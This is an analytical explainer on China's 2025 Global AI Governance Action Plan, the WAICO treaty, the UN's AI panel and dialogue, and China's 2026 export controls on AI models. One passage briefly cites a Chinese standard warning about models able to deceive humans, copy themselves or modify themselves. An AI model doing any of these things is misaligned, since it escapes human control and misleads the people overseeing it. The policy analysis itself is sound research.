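# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025)

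## Origins and text of the Action Plan

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) is a thirteen-point document on how countries should develop, share and regulate artificial intelligence. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual meeting in Shanghai with strong backing from the Chinese state, published it on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the US government had published a quite different document with a similar name, America's AI Action Plan. AI governance is a loose term for the laws, technical standards, tests and institutions through which governments and others try to steer the technology. Little of it is binding internationally, and several governments, including China's, have put forward texts on what it should become. In November 2025 China sent a UN commission four such texts, of which the Action Plan was the latest and longest. The UN's trade and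 development body, UNCTAD, published them as *Contribution by China* (2025).

### Who issued it, and with what force

The Action Plan is non-binding. It is not a treaty and lists no signatories. In the official English version, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), most sentences begin with "We need to", but "we" is never identified. The Chinese version, which the news site Huanqiu carried as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), omits the pronoun in all thirteen points. Most of its sentences are strings of verbs without a subject ("promote", "explore", "strengthen"). This style is ordinary for a Chinese policy document, but it leaves unclear who is supposed to do the work.

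Accounts of the plan's authorship differ slightly. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing AI safety organisation whose staff attended the conference, pointed out in a *Special Edition* of its newsletter that the plan was released in the conference's name and not directly by the central government. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu suggested wider involvement, thanking "all countries for their contributions to its adoption" (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, likewise described a joint release by China and its international partners (Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua). Neither named a partner. More than thirty other countries and international organisations attended a ministerial meeting at the conference, but Concordia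 AI reported no immediate outputs from it. Until someone publishes a list of governments that endorsed the text, it is safer to describe the plan as a Chinese document presented to an international audience.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan as a General Assembly document, and the UN issued it as A/79/980. His letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), presents the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had agreed to the year before. Circulation shares a text with other delegations, but it involves no vote and gives the text no legal effect.

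### The line from 2023

The plan's predecessor is the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. It sets out principles in eleven short proposals. The version that Zhang (2023) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* includes respect for national sovereignty, testing according to level of risk, a larger voice for developing countries, and support for discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, wording that fits US controls on chip exports.

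In 2024 the emphasis moved to development. On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution proposed by China. Capacity building means helping countries gain the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. The resolution passed without a vote, with over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In it, member states encouraged one another to offer training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

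In September 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad, non-binding statement on international cooperation, and its annex on digital matters, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for both on 26 August 2025. Within days of the Compact's adoption, China issued a national offer to complement it, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.

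Much of the July 2025 plan's wording comes directly from the September 2024 offer, including the passages on helping the Global South "truly" gain access to AI, exploring a global platform for sharing data, building joint laboratories, and protecting the digital rights of women and children. The preamble's line about unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks follows Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, as summarised in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

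The Action Plan copies sentences from the September 2024 text but removes China as their subject, and does not mention China anywhere. In the earlier text, "China is ready to" cooperate in various ways, and the Chinese government "will hold" ten workshops by the end of 2025.

China's UN filings show the same shift towards development. In 2023 China asked the UN to file its Initiative under five agenda items, including international security, the criminal use of information technology and the convention on biological weapons. It filed the Action Plan under a single item, on follow-up to UN conferences in the economic and social fields. The capacity-building resolution is under the same item.

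### Six principles and thirteen points

The preamble lists six "objectives and principles": AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The plan does not rank them or explain how to resolve conflicts between them, which can easily arise between sovereignty and open cooperation.

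Four of the points are about getting AI into use. Point 1 is a general appeal to governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, social organisations and citizens to build digital infrastructure and spread the technology, partly in support of the UN's 2030 development goals. Point 2, on innovation, covers platforms for scientific cooperation, friendly regulation, and the reduction of "technology barriers", a phrase that is all that remains of the 2023 language on coercive measures. Point 3 lists sectors, from manufacturing and health care to farming and poverty relief, in which countries should apply AI and share what they learn. Point 9 is more clearly addressed than the rest, because it concerns governments as users. It calls for public bodies to be the first to adopt reliable AI for health, education and transport, to assess the systems' safety regularly, and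 to respect patents and software copyright.

In point 6, on data, the plan calls for shared high-quality datasets and a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data". The words "lawful" and "orderly" leave every state room to restrict the free flow. The point also covers privacy and the removal of bias. In point 7, on energy, the plan proposes joint standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI, low-power chips, and the use of AI against climate change. Liang counts this among the plan's original contributions, and it goes further than the 2023 Initiative, which treated climate only as a problem for AI to help solve.

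#### Open source, within limits

Point 5 has attracted attention because Chinese companies give away so many of their models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that is open source in the strict sense also comes with its code and enough information about its training for others to study and rebuild it. Much public discussion uses "open source" for both kinds of model, and the Action Plan does not define the term.

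Point 5 of the Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable" platforms to host them, a compliance system, technical safety guidelines, and better compatibility between products. It names two kinds of material to share, technical documentation and API documentation (the instructions for connecting one program to another). Neither the Chinese nor the English version of point 5 contains the words "model", "weights" or "training code". A company could publish its manuals and support a developer forum while keeping its best model closed, and still act within the text. The 2023 Initiative covered open source more briefly but more bluntly, calling for AI technologies to be made available to the public on open-source terms.

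The last clause of point 5 limits the open flow to "non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源). It does not require anyone to define "sensitive", so in practice each government decides for itself, and the commitment is compatible with almost any export control, Chinese or American. Point 5 acknowledges the risks of openness only implicitly, through the compliance system and the guidelines, whereas the General Assembly's 2024 resolution noted potential risks alongside the benefits. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists a separate International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative from the same opening ceremony.

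#### Capacity building

Points 4 and 12 contain the offer to developing countries. Point 4 covers physical infrastructure (clean power, networks, data centres and computing power) and a unified system of standards for computing power. It calls for countries to help the Global South develop AI "in line with their national conditions", which applies the sovereignty principle to technology policy.

Point 12 is more specific, and it has an addressee. The drafters "encourage leading countries in AI" to take six kinds of action:

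- cooperation on AI infrastructure
- joint laboratories
- platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country accepts another's test results
- education and training
- events that match suppliers with buyers
- joint datasets and language corpora

This point combines aid, research and trade promotion. Matchmaking events help poor countries find technology and Chinese vendors find customers, and mutual recognition would spare both sides repeated testing. The text uses the verb "encourage" (鼓励) and does not name the leading countries.

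#### Standards and safety

In Point 8, on technical standards, the Action Plan supports the existing international bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission). It calls for industry to play a large part and for faster work on standards for security, industry and ethics.

Point 10 is the only one wholly about safety. Countries should assess risks promptly and prepare responses to them. They should "explore" categorised and tiered management, meaning rules that vary with the type of system and the level of risk. They should build a system for testing and evaluating AI, share information on threats, and develop emergency response. They should also keep training data secure, spend more on research, and develop AI whose workings people can interpret. To prevent misuse, they should "explore"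 traceability systems, which would let an investigator trace an AI service's output back to its source.

The plan covers a respectable list of safety topics, which Concordia AI took as a strong signal of support for international safety measures, but it contains few concrete requirements. It sets no thresholds for the tiers, names no capabilities that a test must look for, and does not describe an emergency. The wording on tiered management has even softened since 2023, from "carry out" in China's earlier text to a call for countries to explore it.

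#### The United Nations and everyone else

In point 11, the Action Plan calls on countries to fulfil the Global Digital Compact, to "take the U.N. as the main channel" (以联合国为主渠道), and to get the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue running early. The main-channel phrase had already appeared in WAIC's July 2024 declaration. The phrase is a commitment to the UN's precedence, but it leaves room for other channels. Point 11 describes a "multilateral" system, a matter for states, which are to respect one another's sovereignty and "developmental differences".

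Under Point 13, companies should talk to each other and cooperate on ethics and safety in particular fields, while think tanks and forums should keep researchers, developers and officials in contact. The English heading uses the term "multi-stakeholder", which in internet governance describes arrangements in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. The Chinese heading has only 多方参与, "participation by many parties". The standard Chinese term for "multi-stakeholder", 多利益攸关方, appears in the 2023 Initiative but not here.

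### What the text leaves out

The Chinese and English versions agree on the main omissions. The table gives the nearest thing in the text to each missing subject.

| Missing subject | Nearest wording in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Deadlines | "Early operation" of the two UN bodies; the only year is 2030, in the name of the UN agenda |
| Budgets | More investment in research and development, with no sum or fund |
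| Responsible bodies | Standards organisations and the UN; no ministry or secretariat |
| Human rights (人权) | Privacy; "rights and interests" of women and children |
| Military AI (军事) | None |
| Catastrophic risk (灾难性风险) | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Loss of control (失控) | "Controllability"; "safety and controllability" |
| The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | "Inclusive governance platforms" |

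Concordia AI found it unclear how the plan would advance, because no government body had been publicly identified to implement it and there was no clear mechanism for doing so. Separately, the UN Secretary-General had submitted a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), on 2 July, just over three weeks before the conference.

The Action Plan does not mention WAICO, although Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the conference where the plan was released, on the same day. Ma presented WAICO as a separate proposal still under discussion with interested countries, and the plan could hardly assign work to a body that did not yet exist.

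On human rights, the Action Plan follows the pattern of the documents China controls. The 2023 Initiative, which China wrote alone, refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" but does not mention human rights. The 2024 resolution, which China also proposed but which had to win the support of the whole General Assembly, mentions human rights five times, including once in a demand that countries respect them in AI cooperation.

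In the 2023 Initiative, China asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military uses of AI, and asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither sentence is in the Action Plan. The 2024 resolution also left military AI aside, but did so explicitly.

"Controllability" is a weak substitute for the line on human control. Senior Chinese leaders used the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" for years. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems (*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024).

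Chinese officials were familiar with the concept of extreme AI risks. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese standard that told AI providers to be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found more discussion of catastrophic risks in the second version of China's domestic safety framework than in the first. On the day the plan was released, Li argued in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI. No public account explains why the sentence was dropped from the plan. The drafters may have thought extreme risks did not suit a text aimed at countries still short of computing power, but this is a guess.

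### Two translation problems

The English preamble opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", but in the Chinese version AI "can also be" (也可以是) such a good. Xi's April speech had the same qualification, so the Chinese wording is unlikely to be a slip. Economists define a public good as something that people cannot easily be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish, like a lighthouse. Most advanced AI does not meet the first condition, since companies charge for it and governments restrict the chips. Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely, for something a country provides to the world; Ma applied it to WAICO. On either definition, the English wording implies that a country restricting access to AI is withholding something that belongs to everyone, while the Chinese wording expresses an aspiration that somebody has to act on.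 The UN's Spanish translation of A/79/980 follows the English, so the stronger claim has spread further.

The word 安全 (*anquan*) is another problem because it covers both safety, the absence of accidental harm, and security, protection against attack or threat. The official translators had to choose each time. In point 5, they called the open-source platforms "secure" but used "safety" for the related guidelines, although the Chinese word is the same. In point 8, they wrote of standards for "security, industry and ethics", while Concordia AI's English summary uses "safety" instead of "security". Neither choice is a mistake, but the number of times "safety" appears in the English plan depends partly on the translators' decisions.

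The ambiguity is also political. Sheehan notes that 安全 in Chinese usage covers extreme risks, cybersecurity and control over politically sensitive content. Wasil and Durgin's extracts support this. The standard that warned about self-replicating models also listed content violating "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's conception are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Action Plan does not mention political content, so reading censorship into point 10 would go beyond the text. But point 10 aims for a "widely recognized safety governance framework", which would require governments to agree on which meanings of 安全 it covers, and the plan's wording allows each government to endorse its own version.

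The text is reasonable evidence of China's priorities, because it gives more space to access, infrastructure and the UN's role than to dangerous capabilities. It also puts a few positions on record that other governments can quote to Beijing, such as support for the UN panel. It is much weaker evidence of intent. For example, it omits the line on human control, even though the premier defended the same idea at the conference. It also offers almost nothing that outsiders could use to check whether China delivers. They could count the ten workshops that China promised in September 2024, but the Action Plan contains no comparable number.

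## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

WAICO could take on several tasks that the Action Plan leaves unassigned. It is easier to judge than the plan because it now has a founding agreement and members. But China and its partners set it up outside the UN, which the plan calls the main channel for AI governance.

### From proposal to agreement

Li Qiang's proposal of July 2025 named Shanghai as the likely headquarters but left most other details undecided. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies in Gyeongju, South Korea. This was the first time China's top leader had raised the idea at a multilateral summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi hoped the organisation would provide "public goods" through cooperation on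 development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Before July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement and describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote international cooperation and governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not mention human rights, although promoting respect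 for them is one of the Charter's purposes.

The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists three main functions for the organization in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting an open-source ecosystem. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the magazine India's World, adds capacity building and coordination with UN processes, and names two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The detail about the organs needs confirming because the magazine prepared the explainer with AI assistance and none of the other accounts mentions them.

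None of these accounts explains how the Council votes, who funds the organisation, what a country must do to qualify for membership, or how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The voting and funding rules matter most, because equal votes would give other members less influence if the host country paid most of the bills and supplied most of the staff. Outsiders cannot tell how far China controls the organisation until the members publish those terms.

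### The founders

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories and names six others. Together with Caixin Global (2026) and the accounts above, it identifies 21 of the 29 by name.

| Group | Number | Countries named |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | China |
| Rest of Asia | 12 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
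| Africa | 10 | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Signed on 30 and 31 July | 8 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

China is very probably one of the 29. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists it among them. AsiaOne's figures add up to 28, so China could be the 29th if it isn't already counted among AsiaOne's twelve Asian signatories.

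Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight later signatures, which bring the total to 37. However, Xinhua reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun counted 38 founding members on 9 November. China would account for the difference if the original 29 excluded it, but Forum Macao's statement clearly indicates that the 29 included China, so a ninth late signatory seems the better explanation.

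Attendance at the conference was wider than the organisation's membership. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations came, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). India sent a delegation but did not sign, and India's World notes that it was the only founding member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, not to join.

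On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Signing such a treaty usually shows an intention to join, and ratification makes the commitment binding. Guo described China as the first country to ratify and spoke of advancing the organisation's preparations and getting it to operate as a real entity. As of December 2026, the organisation is known to have 38 founding members and one reported ratification, and it is still being set up.

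### Scoring WAICO against other bodies

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to place the proposed body among its rivals. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They coded fifteen governance instruments, a loose category that runs from summit declarations to the EU's AI Act, the European Union's binding law on the technology. For each one they judged how much emphasis the founding text places on several families of principles, and gave each family 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the families go into an index:

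orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score puts an instrument on the sovereignty-and-development side, and a negative score puts it on the rights-and-safety side. The authors also rated breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Their formalisation score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are ten of their fifteen cases:

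| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
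| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO was designed to fill a gap, because no established multilateral body combined open membership, no test of political values, and an agenda centred on development. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is an obvious counterexample, since nearly every state belongs to it and it works on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues replied that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general-purpose body for AI governance. The distinction is fair, but it makes the gap WAICO would fill rather narrow.

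Scoring the Action Plan shows a bigger problem with the index itself. The scores here are illustrative and do not come from the study. Sovereignty, development and openness each get 1, because all three are among the plan's six principles and come up again in its points. Safety also gets 1, because "safety and controllability" is a principle and point 10 is entirely about risk. Rights get 0, because the plan never mentions human rights. The total is (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2.0, the same as WAICO's. A more generous coder might give rights 0.5 for the passages on privacy and on women and children, which would lower the total to +1.5.

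A document can therefore earn full marks on safety and still score +2.0, far toward the side that is supposed to contrast with safety. A text that covers sovereignty and development but ignores safety completely could get the same score, though the two documents are very different for anyone worried about dangerous AI. The formula also adds three families and subtracts only two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0 and land on the sovereignty-and-development side.

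UNESCO's recommendation, an ethics text open to all states, already has that score. The 2023 Initiative, the only instrument the study places beside WAICO in the supposedly empty corner, scores just half a point higher, the smallest difference the coding allows. Whether the corner is empty therefore depends partly on where its boundary lies.

The study acknowledges most of its other weaknesses. Its scores are judgements, and it did not test whether independent coders would agree with them. The two axes were chosen from theory in advance, so the data could not have shown that another division mattered more. The study also relied on an announcement for WAICO but on negotiated legal texts for several competitors, and announcements tend to be broader and friendlier. It is useful for comparing what these bodies advertise. It can show that China was offering something unlike the Western-led groups,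 but it provides little evidence of how safe or open the result will be.

WAICO's formalisation score is already out of date. The organization now has a charter, a defined membership and apparently a secretariat on paper, which would raise the score from 1 to 3. That would match the scores of the UN's panel and dialogue, even though those have begun work and WAICO has not.

### Three predictions and the founders

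Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can be checked against the signing. They correctly expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. None of the 21 named founders belongs to the G7 or the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, and Brunei is the only clearly rich country among the eight later signatories. The absence of advanced economies is more informative than the majority of developing countries, which almost any large organisation would have because most of the world's states are developing.

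They also predicted that the founding arrangements would impose no political or values-based condition on entry. The public summaries contain no such condition, which would have made it hard to assemble a membership that includes Brazil, Iran, Brunei and Cuba. The prediction looks right, but only the agreement's membership clause could confirm it. Even if membership is legally open to every government, the organization may attract only those that are comfortable with its host.

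Finally, they predicted that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values. Brazil and Serbia belong to both. Senegal, the Partnership's only African member, would be a third if it is among the six African founders that the accounts above do not name. None of the eight later signatories belongs to the Partnership. The two unnamed Asian founders could add to the overlap, though India's World found no strongly Western-aligned country in the group.

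An overlap of two or three out of 38 is small, but chance would not have produced a large one. The Partnership had 28 member countries, besides the EU, before it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. If 38 of the UN's 193 members had joined WAICO at random, five or six of them would have come from that list, or about nine if the list is the enlarged Partnership, which includes the whole OECD. Both comparisons support the idea of two separate camps, the second more strongly. Brazil is an exception, a large democracy that evidently saw no need to choose between them.

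### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has two bodies of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose terms the General Assembly set in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. Its job is to summarise each year the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting at which governments and others discuss that evidence and compare their approaches. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

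By July 2026 the panel had produced a preliminary report. In the report's summary, the experts promised a balanced analysis without undue optimism or pessimism. They described the potential benefits of AI as enormous if countries introduce it thoughtfully.

The main disagreement emerged at the Dialogue, which met in Geneva the week before the WAICO signing. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs (TNW, citing Reuters), while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality. China makes the same case for access throughout the Action Plan.

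China has also organised support within the UN. With Zambia, it leads a Group of Friends on AI capacity building, an informal circle of delegations that promotes the subject in New York. Caixin Global reports that work on WAICO accelerated after the two countries' campaign there. China has joined a UN-initiated capacity-building network, which had more than 20 member countries by July 2026. Guterres announced in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development.

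### Does WAICO fit the "main channel"?

Read literally, WAICO is compatible with the UN's role as the main channel for AI governance, since a main channel need not be the only one. Many respectable organisations work outside the UN system. WAICO's founders invoke the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony. His attendance did not endorse everything in the agreement, but he would have been unlikely to attend the launch of an open rival to the UN.

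In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. Three years later, it was hosting one outside that framework. No public document explains the change. One plausible reason is speed, since a group of willing countries can sign an agreement without first persuading the United States. Another is influence, since China can have at most two of the 40 experts on the UN panel, whereas it initiated WAICO, hosts it and was the first country to ratify its agreement.

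Guey and colleagues considered three possible roles for WAICO, and the founding agreement has changed how likely each one looks. They thought it well placed to compete with the Western-led groups because it offers an alternative to governments that those groups exclude or ignore. The list of founding members fits this view, except that Brazil and Serbia have also kept ties with the Western-led groups. So far WAICO is competing for members and attention, and it has not issued a standard or rule that conflicts with anyone else's.

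WAICO would complement the UN by doing practical work that the panel and the Dialogue cannot do, such as training officials and making computer systems compatible, so it would conflict little with either. It would overlap with other parts of the UN. The ITU already develops technical standards, a role the Action Plan supports, yet the RCC puts harmonising standards first among WAICO's functions. A UN development fund would also seek money and projects in the same countries as WAICO. Whether the two sides cooperate will depend on budgets that neither has published.

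Guey and colleagues preferred to see WAICO as "a caucus with an address", a meeting place where developing countries would agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. The idea suits the membership, but developing countries already have the Group of 77, their long-standing negotiating bloc at the UN, and China and Zambia already have their Group of Friends. If China wanted only a caucus, it would hardly need a treaty, a secretariat and a mandate on technical standards. These features, along with Guo's emphasis in November on "practical cooperation" and capacity building, suggest an organisation meant to run programmes.

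On paper, the view that WAICO complements the UN is slightly stronger, with competition most likely over standards. The Dialogue's next session, due in New York in 2027, will be the first at which WAICO's members could arrive with a joint position. If they do, the view that WAICO acts as a caucus within the UN will look much stronger.

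## China's conduct since 2025 on open models, capacity building and safety

WAICO is still being set up, so the evidence on whether China is following the Action Plan comes from its companies and ministries. The record is clearest on open models because outsiders can see the releases. Most of the public material on capacity building consists of offers.

### Open models and who uses them

Point 5 of the Action Plan promised open-source communities and the sharing of technical documents. Chinese companies have shared much more than that. On 16 July 2026, the day of the WAICO signing, the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, a day early, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026),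 an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington.

Cheung and Wang also cite other researchers' figures on uptake. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other model family. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

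These figures are good evidence of reach but measure use only loosely. One developer can download the same model many times, and thousands of people can use a single copy. A derivative may be a serious adaptation to a new language or just a quickly made compressed version. Download counts also exclude most use of the leading American models, which customers access online because the companies don't release the weights. Chinese models could therefore be downloaded more than American models but used less.

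The size of some open models also limits who can use them. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article by Rong (荣, 2026) in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, reports that Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. At four bits each, a common level of compression, two trillion parameters take up about a terabyte of memory, so storing them requires at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few universities in poor countries could run it, and most would do better with one of the smaller Qwen models.

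The Action Plan probably had little to do with Chinese companies' release of open models. DeepSeek published its R1 model six months before the plan appeared, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons for openness. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said in an interview that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API", meaning a connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Scarce computing power is another reason, because a company that publishes its models' weights gets help from developers who use their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

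Firms don't release models openly when they see less advantage in doing so. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed while publishing most of the Qwen 3 family. Other firms could also stop releasing open models, and nothing in the Action Plan would prevent this.

### The turn towards control

Meanwhile, Chinese officials were becoming more protective. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at a roundtable organised by the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would be subject to security assessments and export controls. Core technology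 that affected national security would in principle not be open-sourced.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that by early July the Ministry of Commerce had met firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials reportedly also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. The scope of the limits was undecided, and they might have applied only to future models. OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that the ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of model weights, although customers abroad would still have access to the models as services.

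Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July despite the talks, ten days after Xi Jinping encouraged open source and sharing in his speech at the opening of WAIC.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry formally proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to the national export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, while those on its restricted list go through a review. Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

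The technology behind a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions, which Rong lists:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its capability ranks in the global top ten

The ministries would restrict the export of models trained on China's "important data" and ban the export of those trained on its "core data", whatever their size. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have separate thresholds, including the ability to break a job into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them successfully. Agents above the performance thresholds would move from the restricted to the prohibited list if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

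### What a foreign user could still do

The controls apply only if restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese chatbot receives an answer, but the model stays in China. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson therefore said that the controls do not cover online services, even those that run on a restricted model. The table lists types of user connection from loosest to closest.

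| What the foreign user wants | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| To use a chatbot, app, website or API | Outside the controls |
| To run a light version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| To download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| To download a restricted model that is not yet public | Possible once the developer publishes it, under an automatic licence |
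| To use an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad | The exporter needs a licence, which can be automatic on the company's own overseas cloud |
| To buy or license restricted technology | The exporter needs a licence |
| To obtain a model trained on "core data" | Prohibited |

Rong expects the proposal to place no real restriction on existing open models such as Kimi K3, the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public under a permissive licence. Beijing cannot recall copies of these models that people abroad have already downloaded. ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than two trillion parameters, is closed, so it does not qualify for the exemption for open models, but foreigners could still use it through an online service.

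New open releases are more exposed to the export restrictions. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that they could receive automatic licences, and the ministry's spokesperson promised that companies could in most cases export as soon as they had filed. If officials apply the rules this way, developers abroad will hardly notice the change. But a company with a restricted model would still have to go to the ministry before publication, which gives officials a chance to refuse.

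Under an interim rule that took effect immediately, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The rule applies until the revised catalogue comes into force, and it also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

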